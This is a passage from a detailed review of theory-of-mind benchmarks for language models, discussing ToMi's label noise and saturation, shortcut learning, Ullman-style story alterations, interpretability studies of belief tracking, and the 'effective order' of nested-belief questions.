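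Leaving out the memory and reality questions also changes the average. In the test by Wilf and colleagues, GPT-4 averaged 66.5% with those questions included and 58% on belief questions alone. The 59% that Sap and colleagues reported for GPT-4 also covers only belief questions, so the two papers agree closely.

The answer format also affects scores. ToMi originally had no answer options, and Wilf and colleagues found that models often gave an answer such as "the front yard" when both containers were in the front yard. Only a container counts as correct, so Wilf and colleagues added the two containers to each question as options. Sclar and colleagues found that Flan-T5-XXL, a Google model, also tended to give this kind of answer.

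Models may also decline to answer. On two of the new sets of stories that Sclar and colleagues wrote, GPT-3.5 scored 1% and 0% because it kept replying that the text did not contain enough information. With SymbolicToM, it scored 100% on both. Open-ended questions can therefore produce a score near zero for a model that declines to answer rather than answering wrongly. Offering answer options reduces this problem but does not remove it. The Llama 2 models often declined even when they had two containers to choose from, which is one reason some of their scores were below 50%.

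Joint accuracy would be stricter than any of these averages, but Jung and colleagues did not use it because many stories in the corrected dataset no longer have all six questions. We can estimate it roughly for GPT-4 with TimeToM, which got every memory and reality question right, along with 95.5% of first-order and 94.5% of second-order questions. If its errors were independent, it would get all six questions right for 0.955² × 0.945², or about 81%, of stories. It would therefore get at least one question wrong in almost one story in five, despite averaging 96%.

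### Stories that do not settle the answer

A model can also lose points because the story leaves the answer open. *OpenToM* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from ToMi. Oliver, Logan and Jack enter the dining room, and the next sentence places some stockings in a drawer. Oliver leaves, and Logan moves the stockings to a crate. The question is where Oliver will look for them.

The expected answer is the drawer, but the story never mentions that Oliver noticed the stockings. If he didn't, the right answer is that nobody can tell. Oliver may also still be able to see into the dining room after he leaves it, if no wall blocks his view. If he sees Logan move the stockings, he may look in the crate.

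Most readers will accept the convention that people see everything in their own room and nothing outside it, as children do in the Sally-Anne task. Offering only the drawer and the crate as options also makes the convention easier to guess. The objection is strongest for open answers, where a model can reasonably answer "unknown" but gets no credit for it.

Sclar and colleagues found a more serious ambiguity, which also misleads people. For example, Oliver and Ethan are in the front yard, and an object is in a basket. Ethan goes to the kitchen, and Oliver then moves the object to another container. Under ToMi's labels, Ethan always thinks the object is in the basket. In a study of 20 people, 80% agreed when the object was a hat moved to a box, but only 20% agreed when it was an apple moved to a pantry. Pantries are usually in or near kitchens, so people presumably assumed that Ethan could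 see Oliver put the apple there.

The reader also has to infer where the basket is, as with the suitcase in the story of Carter and Abigail. Sclar et al. fixed both problems by adding a sentence after each mention of a container to state which room it is in. Wilf et al., Hou et al. and Jung et al. all used the corrected stories.

### Wrong answers and the highest possible score

Label noise, such as the wrong listed answers that Arodi and Cheung found in ToMi, lowers the score a model can reach by answering correctly. Sap and colleagues generated new stories with ToMi's published code and found false-belief questions whose listed answer was the object's real location. Removing the affected items cut their development set from 5,994 questions to 5,170, a loss of almost 14%.

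Even a low rate of errors has a large effect on joint accuracy. Suppose that 3% of the answers are wrong and that the errors are independent of each other. A perfect reasoner would then have an average accuracy of 97%, but its chance of matching all six listed answers for a story would be

(1 − 0.03)⁶ = 0.97⁶ ≈ 0.83

If 3% of the answer labels were wrong, with errors occurring independently, and each story had six questions, a model that answered every question correctly would have a joint accuracy of about 83%. If the errors all fell in different stories, they would affect 18% of stories and the maximum would be 82%. If they were concentrated in as few stories as possible, six to a story, the maximum would be 97%.

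The released test set seems to be much noisier than this. You et al. wrote a program that answers second-order questions from a record of who witnessed which event. Its answers matched the released ones on all 550 questions labelled "ToM", but on only 68% of the 1,448 labelled "no-ToM". You et al. consider this gap consistent with the errors that Arodi and Cheung reported. The gap would also fit Sap et al.'s findings if ToMi's generator failed to detect some false beliefs, labelled those questions "no-ToM" and listed the object's real location as the answer.

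If the program is right in every case, about 463 of the 5,994 test answers (7.7%) are wrong, and a perfect reasoner's average accuracy could be at most about 92%. The errors are all in second-order questions, and each of the 999 stories has two of those, so between 232 and 463 stories are affected. A perfect reasoner's maximum joint accuracy is therefore between 54% and 77%.

EntNet's joint accuracy of 66.8% in 2019 lies within that range, so a model that answered every question correctly might have scored lower than EntNet did. A trained model can exceed the limit for correct answers because the errors follow a pattern, which it can learn from training data with the same errors.

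### When it is accurate to call ToMi saturated

A model can average close to 100% on the corrected version. When Jung and colleagues ran PercepToM with a checked record of who perceived each sentence, instead of the model's own list, Claude 3 Sonnet scored 98.7% on both the false-belief and the true-belief questions. The GPT-3 model that Sclar and colleagues trained on ToMi did about as well. Mislabeled answers in the dataset are therefore unlikely to explain much of GPT-4 Turbo's shortfall on the true-belief questions, where it scored 82.4% with PercepToM.

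The memory and reality questions have been saturated since at least 2023, when GPT-4 answered all of them correctly with every prompt that Wilf and colleagues tried. The false-belief questions are saturated for the strongest methods. GPT-4 with TimeToM, GPT-4 Turbo with PercepToM and GPT-4o with only step-by-step reasoning all scored between 98.7% and 100%, so these questions barely distinguish them. The true-belief questions still do, with scores ranging from 73% to 91% for the same three systems.

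No score in the table shows that a model has saturated the whole test without special prompts or added programs. GPT-4o came closest on the corrected stories, averaging 77.3% on belief questions. Even a higher score would call for some caution, because ToMi has been public since 2019 and its stories may have been in a model's training data. Sap and colleagues raised this concern in 2023, after OpenAI had acknowledged that GPT-4's training data included part of another public test collection.

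The low unaided scores are also too old to show what current models can do. HopToM, You et al.'s own benchmark, has longer stories than ToMi and asks for open-ended answers. With step-by-step prompts, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 got between 93% and 98% of its first-order questions right, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro got 76%. The first three models would probably do well on ToMi's first-order questions too. They scored much lower on HopToM's second-order questions, between 58% and 63%.

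## Can a model pass without tracking beliefs?

A model that says Abigail will look for the potato in the suitcase may have worked out that she missed the move. It may instead have learned from thousands of similar stories that the first container is the right answer when a character leaves before the object is moved. Or it may have learned from its training text that stories like this are false-belief tests, in which the character looks where the object used to be. The answer is the same in all three cases, so it can't show how the model arrived at it.

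Researchers can separate these explanations by changing the story. A model that has learned how a dataset arranges its sentences should do badly on new arrangements, as Sclar and colleagues found with a GPT-3 model they trained on ToMi. A model that recognises a famous test should keep giving the usual answer after a detail has made it wrong, such as Abigail watching Carter through a window. A model that tracks beliefs should change its answer when the character's knowledge changes, and keep it when only the wording does. Researchers can also alter a model's internal calculations to find out which information its answer depends on.

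### Learning the dataset's structure

*Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested how far a small model can get with a little training. The study used five versions of the open model Qwen2.5, with between 0.5 and 7 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and trained each on 3,200 questions, none of them from ToMi. Of these, 2,000 came from the script used to generate Hi-ToM, a dataset with five characters per story and questions up to fourth-order belief. The other 1,200 came from ExploreToM, a dataset of stories that a search program selected because they were difficult for models.

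Each model went through two kinds of training, starting afresh each time. In answer-only training (supervised fine-tuning), it learned to reproduce the correct answers. In reinforcement learning, it wrote out its reasoning and then an answer. A program added 2 points for a correct answer and subtracted 2 for a wrong one, and another point depended on using the right format. The program did not score the quality of the reasoning. The models then scored as follows on ToMi.

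| Parameters | Before training | Answer-only training | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 29.4% | 77.8% | 54.3% |
| 1.5 billion | 54.1% | 76.3% | 75.9% |
| 3 billion | 47.8% | 79.6% | 80.2% |
| 7 billion | 54.7% | 80.9% | 74.0% |
| 7 billion, long-text version | 54.9% | 81.1% | 81.1% |

A model with half a billion parameters, trained on a few thousand examples from other datasets, scored 16 points higher than GPT-4o. GPT-4o, which is much larger but had none of this training, scored 62.0%.

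The comparison makes the small model look better than it should. GPT-4o-mini, the cheaper version of GPT-4o, scored 70.6% on the same test, so the prompt or the scoring probably explains part of GPT-4o's result. The small model's starting score of 29% is also well below what guessing between the two containers would get, which suggests that many of its answers named neither. Part of its improvement may come from learning what an answer should look like.

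A score of 78% also doesn't require much success with false beliefs, because a respondent who always overlooks them would average at least 76%, depending on the version of the test set. Lu and colleagues report only the average for ToMi, so their trained models may still have failed most of the false-belief questions.

The results on the other datasets are harder to dismiss. Answer-only training raised the 0.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on fourth-order questions from 24% to 88%, even though none of the training questions went beyond third-order belief. GPT-4o scored 46%. But the same script generated both the training stories and these test stories, so the model may have learned a pattern in the script's output that still holds when a question includes one more name.

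Two other results suggest that much of what the models learned was specific to the training datasets. After reinforcement learning, the 0.5-billion-parameter model answered 86% of the fourth-order questions and 93% of the ExploreToM questions correctly, but only 54% of ToMi's. Yet ToMi's stories are shorter, and its questions stop at second-order belief. On ExploreToM stories that a language model had rewritten as fuller prose, accuracy after answer-only training fell from 90% to 70% for the 0.5-billion-parameter model and from 96% to 78% for the 7-billion-parameter model.

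Lu and his co-authors focused mainly on the reasoning the models wrote. During reinforcement learning, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's responses became 88% shorter on average, while its accuracy on Hi-ToM rose from 41% to 79%. The two smallest models often just repeated the answer or imitated the form of the prompt. The 7-billion-parameter models wrote responses of about the same length as before, and the long-text version usually listed what each character had done and knew.

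To test whether this reasoning was useful, the researchers gave it to GPT-4o-mini along with the fourth-order questions. Its accuracy rose from 30.5% to 91.8%. When they removed the concluding sentence so that GPT-4o-mini could not simply copy the answer, its accuracy was still 77.3%. Reasoning from the 3-billion-parameter model helped less, with an accuracy of 55.8% without the conclusion.

Lu and colleagues conclude that models may be able to solve current benchmarks without the explicit, human-like simulation of mental states that the benchmarks were meant to test. Their experiment supports this for written reasoning, but the small models may still have tracked beliefs internally without writing them down. To show that the models relied on a shortcut, Lu and colleagues would have had to identify it, as Le and colleagues did for ToM-bAbi, or test the models on stories in which it fails.

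### Recognising a famous test

The Sally-Anne test has appeared in textbooks, articles and websites for forty years, so a language model's training data probably includes many descriptions of it. In February 2023 the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that the best version of GPT-3.5 solved false-belief tasks about as well as nine-year-old children. Within weeks, *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Ullman, 2023) altered two of Kosinski's stories in small ways that should have reversed or removed the false belief.

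In one story, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". She can't see inside, so she should believe that it contains chocolate, and GPT-3.5 gave this answer a 99% probability. In the other, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark moves the cat to a box. GPT-3.5 gave a 98% probability that John thinks the cat is in the basket. The changes to these stories had almost no effect on its answers.

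| Change to the story | What the character should think | GPT-3.5's probability for the old answer |
|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | popcorn | 95% |
| Sam cannot read | the label tells her nothing | 98% |
| A friend has told Sam that the bag holds popcorn, and she believes it | popcorn | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | popcorn | 87% |
| Both of the cat's containers are transparent | in the box | 94% |
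| The cat is on the containers instead of in them, and John looks around | on the box | 97% |
| Mark has phoned John to say he will move the cat, and John believes him | in the box | 97% |
| The question is what Mark thinks, although he moved the cat | in the box | 99% |

Even an extra space could change the model's answer. When the text about the transparent bag continued with "She loves eating", GPT-3.5 correctly preferred "popcorn" at 58%. It preferred "chocolate" when given an earlier version of the prompt that had two spaces before one of the sentences.

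Ullman argued that failures like these should count for more than a high average. A machine that solved a hundred problems such as 5 × 5 but failed completely on 213 × 261 would average above 99%. Its failure would still suggest that it had memorised answers instead of learning to multiply. He also declined to publish a program for generating more variations, because developers could train a model on the output until it passed, without anyone knowing what the model had learned.

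Some of the failures may have little to do with beliefs. In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024) changed the story about the transparent container one step at a time and found that models often missed the common-sense inference that someone who sees a transparent container recognises what is in it. According to Keller and Eisenmann, many of the errors disappeared when the text stated this explicitly. Ullman had allowed that a model might fail because it misunderstood the scene. But this explanation doesn't fit the last row of the table, where the model only has to know that Mark remembers what he did.

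Kosinski's final version, published in 2024, had much stricter controls. A research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote its 40 tasks by hand so that no model could have memorised them. Each task consisted of a false-belief story, three closely matched true-belief stories, and reversed versions of all four. A model had to solve all eight to get credit for the task.

Under these rules GPT-3.5 solved only 20% of the tasks and GPT-4 solved 75%, about as many as six-year-old children. If a model's errors were independent, it would need to get about 96.5% of the individual stories right to solve 75% of the tasks, since 0.965⁸ ≈ 0.75. *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) quotes Kosinski's objection that Ullman based his case on only two of the 40 tasks. But GPT-3.5's low score with matched controls supports Ullman's case about that model. GPT-4's score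 is much better evidence that it can tell true beliefs from false ones, because a model that just recognised the test would have failed the true-belief stories.

### Reasoning models and altered stories

In January 2026, *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, by de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, repeated Ullman's experiment on newer models. They wrote new stories based on his principles because the originals might have been in the models' training data. They gave full credit for a correct answer with correct reasoning, and half credit if the reasoning was nearly right or the model corrected itself when asked why.

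On ordinary Sally-Anne stories, GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and Claude answered every question correctly, including those about second-order belief. Claude also did so with its reasoning turned off. The altered stories were harder. Each figure below is the average for two questions.

| Change to the story | Claude | Claude, reasoning off | GPT-5 | R1 | Grok-3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled box is transparent | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
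| Character cannot read | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| A friend has said what is in the box | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Character wrote the misleading label | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Object moves between transparent containers | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Object is on the containers, not in them | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Character has heard about the move by phone | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

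With reasoning on, Claude made no mistakes on five of the seven changes. With reasoning off, it answered that a boy, Jake, would think a box contained Nike shoes, even though Jake had put toys in it and written the label himself. When asked why, it reversed its answer, explaining that Jake would remember what he had just done. De Haan and his co-authors take this as a sign that the model had the necessary knowledge but did not reliably use it, and that training models to reason makes them more reliable without giving them a new ability. The question "Why?" may also have hinted that the first answer was wrong.

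Every model failed the story in which the object was in plain view. Adu puts a flower on a chest and goes to school, Lin moves it onto a suitcase, and Adu comes back into the room. The models answered that he would look for the flower on the chest. Claude's reasoning included the remark "This is a classic false belief task", which is consistent with recognising the test but overlooking that the story had been changed.

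The failure is weaker evidence than it seems, because the story leaves out a sentence from Ullman's version in which John looks around the room before the question comes. Adu only enters the room, and the text adds that he doesn't know what happened while he was away. A careful reader could reasonably answer that he will turn to the chest first and then notice the flower on the suitcase. The researchers suggest another explanation, that the change is obvious only to someone who can picture the scene. They reject test recognition as a general account because it would not explain the models' improvement on other kinds of story, but accept that they cannot rule it out for every test.

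A larger sample comes from ParaphrasedToMi, on which reasoning models did well with false beliefs but badly with true ones. OpenAI's o3-mini and o1 can spend more or less effort on reasoning, and their scores at each level help to show why. In a false-belief story the right answer is the object's first container. If every wrong answer to a true-belief question also named the first container, the models chose it this often:

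| Model and effort | Belief is false (correct) | Belief is true (wrong) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, low | 62.5% | 34.5% | 28.0 points |
| o3-mini, medium | 90.5% | 61.5% | 29.0 points |
| o3-mini, high | 99.5% | 71.5% | 28.0 points |
| o1, low | 98.5% | 63.0% | 35.5 points |
| o1, medium | 96.0% | 54.5% | 41.5 points |
| o1, high | 97.0% | 51.0% | 46.0 points |

More reasoning raised o3-mini's score on false-belief questions from 62.5% to 99.5%, but it did not make the model better at telling false beliefs from true ones. The model gave the false-belief answer more often to both kinds of question, as would be expected if longer reasoning gave it more chances to treat the question as a false-belief test. More reasoning did help o1 distinguish false beliefs from true ones. Wrong answer labels in the dataset may explain some of the errors on true-belief questions, but if ParaphrasedToMi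 inherited them at the rate found in ToMi's original test set, they would affect only about 15% of those questions.

### What a model can pick up from ordinary text

A model may also respond to much smaller cues than a whole familiar story. Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, tested 41 open models on 192 short passages, all variations on 12 scenarios. In each passage someone moves an object, and its owner is either present or absent. The passage ends with an unfinished sentence such as "John thinks the book is in the". The researchers compared the probabilities that a model gave to the two possible endings:

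log odds = log *P*(first location) − log *P*(second location)

A positive number means the model favours the original location, which is correct only if John missed the move. The researchers varied which location the text mentioned first and last, so a model could not succeed by always repeating the one mentioned last.

Whether the owner was present reliably affected the log odds in 14 of the 41 models (34%). The best models chose the correct location 74.5% of the time and the average was 56.4%, compared with 82.7% for the 613 people who read the same passages. Accuracy rose by about 8 points with each tenfold increase in parameters. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (2026), which covers two of the same model families, found that all the models it tested did best when the character knew as much as the reader. They tended to name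 the object's real location, so their default was the opposite of o3-mini's.

The wording of the last sentence also mattered. Both people and models were more likely to name the first location after "John thinks the book is in the" than after "John looks for the book in the". Trott and colleagues suggest that "thinks" can imply a mistake, because people often use it for claims that are doubtful or false. The effect in people was about as large as the average effect in the models, so patterns in language alone could explain it. The owner's presence had a much larger effect on people than on any of the models, so the language patterns these models had learned could not fully explain its effect on people.

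A benchmark that words all its belief questions with "thinks" therefore makes false-belief questions somewhat easier and true-belief questions harder. The help is small compared with what a high score requires. These models averaged only 56.4% accuracy, so most of them gained little from cues of any kind. However, Trott and colleagues left out the leading closed models, and the largest model in their main sample had 32 billion parameters.

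### How models store who saw what

Testing a model's answers can rule out particular shortcuts, but there may always be another that nobody has thought of. Researchers have also looked for the calculation that produces the answer. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and at each layer it holds a set of numbers for every word. Researchers can run the model on two stories, copy some of these numbers from one run into the other, and see how the answer changes.

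In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) studied how Llama and Qwen models with 14 to 405 billion parameters track beliefs. In their stories, two people in a restaurant each fill an opaque container, for example Bob with beer and Carla with coffee. The model must say what one of them believes a container holds, and is instructed to answer "unknown" if that person could not have found out.

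Prakash and his co-authors found that the model labels people, containers and drinks by order of appearance. At the word "beer", it stores the labels of the person and the container that go with it, in this case "first person" and "first container". To answer a question, it uses the labels of the person and container mentioned there to find the matching drink's label, then uses that label to retrieve the drink. They call each of these steps a lookback.

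The main evidence for the labels comes from an experiment with two stories. In the first, the drinks are beer and then coffee, and the answer is "coffee". In the second, the characters come in the opposite order with new drinks, and the answer is "tea", the drink mentioned first. The researchers copied the numbers at the last word of the second prompt into the model's run on the first. When they copied them from a late layer, the answer became "tea", as expected if the model had already retrieved the drink. When they copied them from a middle layer, the answer became "beer", which was the first drink mentioned in the first story but not the right answer to either. At that stage the numbers must have encoded the label "first drink" rather than the word "tea".

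In a further step, when the text states that Bob can observe Carla's actions, the model creates a label for this relation. It then uses the label to retrieve information about Carla while processing the question. When the researchers copied the label from a story in which one character could see the other into a story in which they could not, the answer changed from "unknown" to the correct drink. These models had learned to extract this information from a sentence and use it, whereas the memory networks of 2017 needed it supplied separately.

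Prakash and colleagues regard this as strong evidence that the models have a systematic way of tracking beliefs. Each experiment used 80 stories that the model already answered correctly, so the evidence shows how the models succeed but not how often they do something else. In these stories, a character who misses an event has no belief about it, whereas in the Sally-Anne test the character has an outdated belief that the model must keep separate from the facts.

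In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) studied how a language model separates what someone believes from what is true. One of their prompts reads "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red", and the model has to complete a sentence about either Anna's belief or the cup. They found that the model stores a colour without marking it as a belief or a fact. When the question comes, a separate mechanism determines whether the model reads out what Anna believes or what is true.

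To test the card, the researchers identified the part of the model's numbers that controlled its answers about beliefs and used it to change answers about reality. It was 87% to 95% as effective on those answers, so it does not distinguish belief from reality. To test the switch, they copied another part of the numbers from a text about the believed colour of a different object. In every case, the model's answer changed from the cup's real colour to the colour Anna believed it to be, not the colour in the other text. Removing this part from one of the models, OLMo-2, reduced its accuracy on belief questions from 96% to zero. The switch for reality was separate, and putting one in place of the other had little effect.

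Steele and colleagues guarded against shortcuts more carefully than most benchmark designers do. In their test, Anna paints a cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees only one of them do it. The order of the painters varies and there are always two colours, so a model cannot pass by naming the last colour or copying the only one. The second precaution was necessary, because on questions about second-order belief, a 3-billion-parameter model scored 94% when the text mentioned one colour and 28% when it mentioned two. When the researchers changed which painter Carol had seen, models with 7 and 14 billion parameters changed their answer about 99% of the time. When the text stated a character's belief outright, adding a sentence about what the character could see almost never changed the answer.

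We would expect a model that tracks beliefs to behave this way. But the text states exactly who saw whom, as it does in the restaurant stories. A reader of ToMi has to work this out from entrances and exits, the step GPT-3.5 found hardest in the tests by Wilf and colleagues. The two studies of internal mechanisms explain what a model can do once it has this information. They also use a handful of story templates, so they can't show that the same model does the same thing on a story that resembles a famous test.

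*Mechanist* (2026) followed the small open model Pythia-1B through training and found "belief heads", parts of the network that the model needs to answer according to a stated belief when that belief conflicts with what it learned about the world. These heads formed at about the same time as the ability itself. The study also found them in a larger Pythia model and in OLMo.

Researchers disagree about whether any of these mechanisms is specific to reasoning about minds. In *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) applied a method from brain imaging to 11 language models. They gave the models ten false-belief stories and ten stories about outdated photographs, the control that Zaitchik introduced for children, and identified the units that responded more strongly to the false-belief stories. Disabling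 the top 1% of these units did not reduce accuracy on ToMi significantly more than disabling random units. Disabling units that responded to difficult arithmetic reduced accuracy more.

Ten stories of each kind may have been too few to find the right units. In *On Emergent Social World Models*, Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) generated 100 for each condition and did find units that mattered for theory of mind. They report suggestive evidence that models also use some of these units to understand implied meanings in conversation. The card and the labels in the other two studies could likewise serve many purposes, since a model must track who did what in any story. A general mechanism can still track beliefs if its output depends on what the character saw.

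## Do nested-belief questions need nested reasoning?

ToMi's questions stop at second-order belief. To make the test harder, researchers have since written questions about what one character thinks another thinks a third thinks, with as many as five characters in the chain. Models usually do worse on these longer questions, but the extra characters don't always require deeper reasoning. If everyone in the chain watched the same event together and nothing has happened since, they all have the same belief, and a respondent can answer by considering any one of them.

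### Tests with more layers

Hi-ToM, the fourth-order dataset with five characters per story, comes from *HI-TOM* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2023). Its stories average about 26 lines and seven containers, compared with nine lines and two containers in ToMi. The characters enter a room that contains an object, and one after another, each either moves it or leaves it in place, then exits. In half of the stories, characters later make deceptive claims about where the object is, either publicly or privately. Under a rule given in the prompt, a listener trusts a speaker who left the room later than the listener did, since that speaker may have seen more.

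Each question has 15 options, so guessing would get about 6.7% right, as *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) points out. GPT-4, the best model in 2023, got 58% right answering directly and 60% reasoning step by step. He et al. also used a form of joint accuracy, which counts an answer only if the model also got every lower-order question about the same story right. On this measure, scores fell from almost perfect on questions about reality to almost zero at fourth order.

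On Hi-ToM, GPT-4 gave the same answer to the fourth-order question as to the first-order question 59.8% of the time, although the correct answers match in only 22.2% of cases. Hi-ToM raises a question's order by adding a character at the front, so the first-order answer is the belief of the last character named. In the ice-cream van story, five-year-olds also mistakenly give the first-order answer to a nested question.

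Hi-ToM's answer key is unreliable for higher-order questions. The dataset includes every question twice, in two prompt formats, and You et al. found that the answer key differs between the two copies for 55 of the 120 fourth-order questions. A model that gave the same answer both times could score at most (65 + 55/2)/120, or 77%, on the fourth-order questions.

A second test gave a much more favourable result. For *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*, Street, Siy and colleagues (2026) wrote seven stories by hand about situations such as infidelity and competition at work. Each comes with 20 statements to judge true or false, half about the characters' mental states and half about facts. Because the stories were new, no model could have memorised them. Memorisation is a real concern with ToMi. Huang, La Malfa and colleagues (2024) report in *A Notion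 of Complexity for Theory of Mind via Discrete World Models* that a version of GPT-3.5, given the beginnings of 100 ToMi items, continued 52 of them word for word.

GPT-4 judged 88.6% of the mental-state statements correctly and adults 90.4%, a difference that was not statistically significant. At sixth order, the highest level, GPT-4 scored 92.9% and adults 82.1%, or 52 and 46 correct judgements out of 56 (14 statements in four conditions). Street and colleagues describe this as better than adult performance, but their test found no significant difference. At fifth order, adults did significantly better than GPT-4, with 98.2% against 82.1%.

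The adult scores also reflect majority verdicts rather than a typical adult's performance. Each of the 29,259 participants judged one statement, and the researchers used the majority's verdict on each statement as the human answer, so a statement that 51% of people got right counted as a full success.

### Counting the events behind a question

Huang and colleagues had already tried to measure difficulty without relying on the wording of the question. They counted the changes in a story that a respondent must follow to reach the answer, then added a discounted count of the irrelevant changes. Across five benchmarks, models made more errors where this total was higher. But the measure doesn't capture how much the characters' beliefs differ. If everyone watches an object move five times, the story has many changes to follow, but all the characters end with the same belief.

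You and colleagues proposed a measure of this difference, called effective order. A nested question names a chain of characters *q* = [*q*₁, …, *q*ₖ], starting with the outermost. The effective order is found as follows:

1. Take each prefix of the chain: the first character alone, then the first two, and so on up to the full chain.
2. For each prefix, find the latest event that settles it. For the first character alone, this is the event that gave them their current belief about the object. For a longer prefix, the first character must have observed the event, and each later character must have shared in it or been seen observing it. A character whom the others wrongly believe to have seen the event counts too.
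3. Count the distinct events.

If *s*ⱼ is the position in the story of the event that settles the *j*-th prefix, the effective order of a question *q* about an object *x* is

*r*(*q*, *x*) = |{*s*₁, …, *s*ₖ}| ≤ *k*

A question has full effective order if *r* = *k*, meaning that every layer depends on a different event. The story in which Abigail leaves before Carter moves the potato has one second-order question with full effective order and one without.

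| Question | Event that settles the first character's belief | Event that settles the full chain | Effective order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where does Carter think Abigail will look? | Carter moves the potato to the envelope | Both see the potato in the suitcase | 2 |
| Where does Abigail think Carter will look? | Both see the potato in the suitcase | Both see the potato in the suitcase | 1 |

The second question has the same answer as "Where will Abigail look?", so a respondent can ignore Carter. The question still isn't trivial, because a respondent who only tracks where the potato is will wrongly answer "envelope".

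The first question has a shortcut too, even though its effective order is 2. A respondent who ignores Carter and works out where Abigail will look correctly answers "suitcase". Effective order doesn't detect this, because every prefix keeps the first character and drops characters only from the end. The shortcut fails in the milk story, where Anne doesn't know that Sally has seen the milk in its new place. You et al. acknowledge that full effective order doesn't rule out answers that happen to coincide, or show how much reasoning a respondent did.

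### How many questions have full order

You et al. worked out the effective order of questions at the highest level of three benchmarks. They used the record of events behind each story instead of the published answers, so ToMi's label noise did not affect the result.

| Benchmark | Questions | Layers in the wording | Mean effective order | Full effective order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToMi | 1,998 | 2 | 1.36 | 36.2% |
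| ExploreToM | 3,298 | 2 | 1.07 | 6.6% |
| Hi-ToM | 120 | 4 | 2.07 | 2.5% |

Almost two thirds of ToMi's second-order questions can be answered from the first character's own belief. In Hi-ToM, the share of questions that require every level of nesting falls from 40.0% at second order to 9.2% at third and 2.5% (three questions) at fourth. The figure for ExploreToM covers only questions about locations, which make up roughly a third of the second-order questions in its released sample. Its yes-or-no questions about who knows what may differ.

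One of Hi-ToM's example stories shows how four layers of belief can reduce to one. Five people are in a hall with a carrot in a red basket. William, Jack and Charlotte leave in turn without touching it. Noah moves it to a green envelope and leaves. Hannah then moves it back to the basket. The question is where Charlotte thinks Jack thinks Hannah thinks William thinks the carrot is.

The published story ends with two claims about the carrot. Without those claims, the effective order would be 1, because all four people saw the carrot in the basket at the start and Charlotte left before anyone moved it. The answer would also be the carrot's real location, so a respondent who ignored all four people's beliefs would get it right. For 85% of Hi-ToM's fourth-order questions, the answer matches either the object's real location or the answer to a shorter version of the question.

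The same audit helps explain the odd pattern of scores in the test by Street et al. They count the respondent's own belief as the first order, so their sixth order should correspond to fifth order in the usual count. They also count mental states that are side by side rather than nested, so the real number of layers is lower still. You et al. used a language model to identify the event behind each layer. The scores for order 2 below follow from the published totals.

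| Order as published | Nested layers | Mean effective order | GPT-4 | Adults (majority verdict) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.00 | 100% | 96.4% |
| 3 | 2 | 1.07 | 94.6% | 92.9% |
| 4 | 3 | 1.50 | 73.2% | 82.1% |
| 5 | 3–4 | 1.50 | 82.1% | 98.2% |
| 6 | 3–4 | 2.00 | 92.9% | 82.1% |

GPT-4 did better at sixth order than at fourth, which would be surprising if each order added a layer of reasoning. Street and colleagues suggest that people switch to a different mental process at fifth order and that GPT-4 may have learned this pattern from human writing. A simpler possibility is that the higher orders add little depth. In 10 of the 21 true statements with at least three layers, the story states the nested mental state outright. GPT-4's result is still good evidence that it understands short stories about people, but it is little evidence of sixth-order reasoning.

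### The same problem in tests of people

Psychologists had already run into this problem with the Imposing Memory Task, an older test for adults whose format Street and colleagues followed. Its results suggested that most people can handle four or five layers. In *Is Recursive "Mindreading" Really an Exception to Limitations on Recursive Thinking?*, Wilson, Hruby and colleagues (2023) examined a nine-layer statement from a recent version of the task. Of the 16 ways to shorten the statement's chain from one end or the other, 14 gave the same answer as the full statement.

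They then wrote new stories in which most shortened chains lead to a wrong answer. On five-layer questions with seven options, where guessing would give 14%, participants got 80% right with the old stories but only 17% with the new ones. Memory doesn't explain the drop, because participants could reread the stories while answering. In a second experiment, other participants reached 45% when the researchers offered a £10 bonus for a perfect score, encouraged them to take their time, and led up to the hardest question one layer at a time.

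In *Does reading words help you to read minds?*, Jones, Trott and Bergen (2024) reached a more optimistic conclusion. Their 117 students did better than chance on questions with up to seven layers, and GPT-3 matched them up to four. The researchers found little sign that students were comparing the answer options or picking up answers from other questions. However, they took their stories from a 2015 study, and Wilson and colleagues had found shortened chains or other flaws in more than half of the questions in that study and a similar one. Jones and colleagues did not test for shortened chains, so their results don't settle whether people can follow all seven layers.

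Questions with a low effective order may also be more realistic. Sclar, Yu and colleagues (2024) generated random stories from ToMi's three kinds of event in *Explore Theory-of-Mind*, which introduced ExploreToM. Between 91% and 95% of the questions had the same answer whichever character they were about. Wilson and colleagues suggest that people may often manage with a shortened chain in daily life. If so, full-order questions test an ability that people seldom need, but the other questions still shouldn't be described as tests of fourth-order reasoning.

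### HopToM

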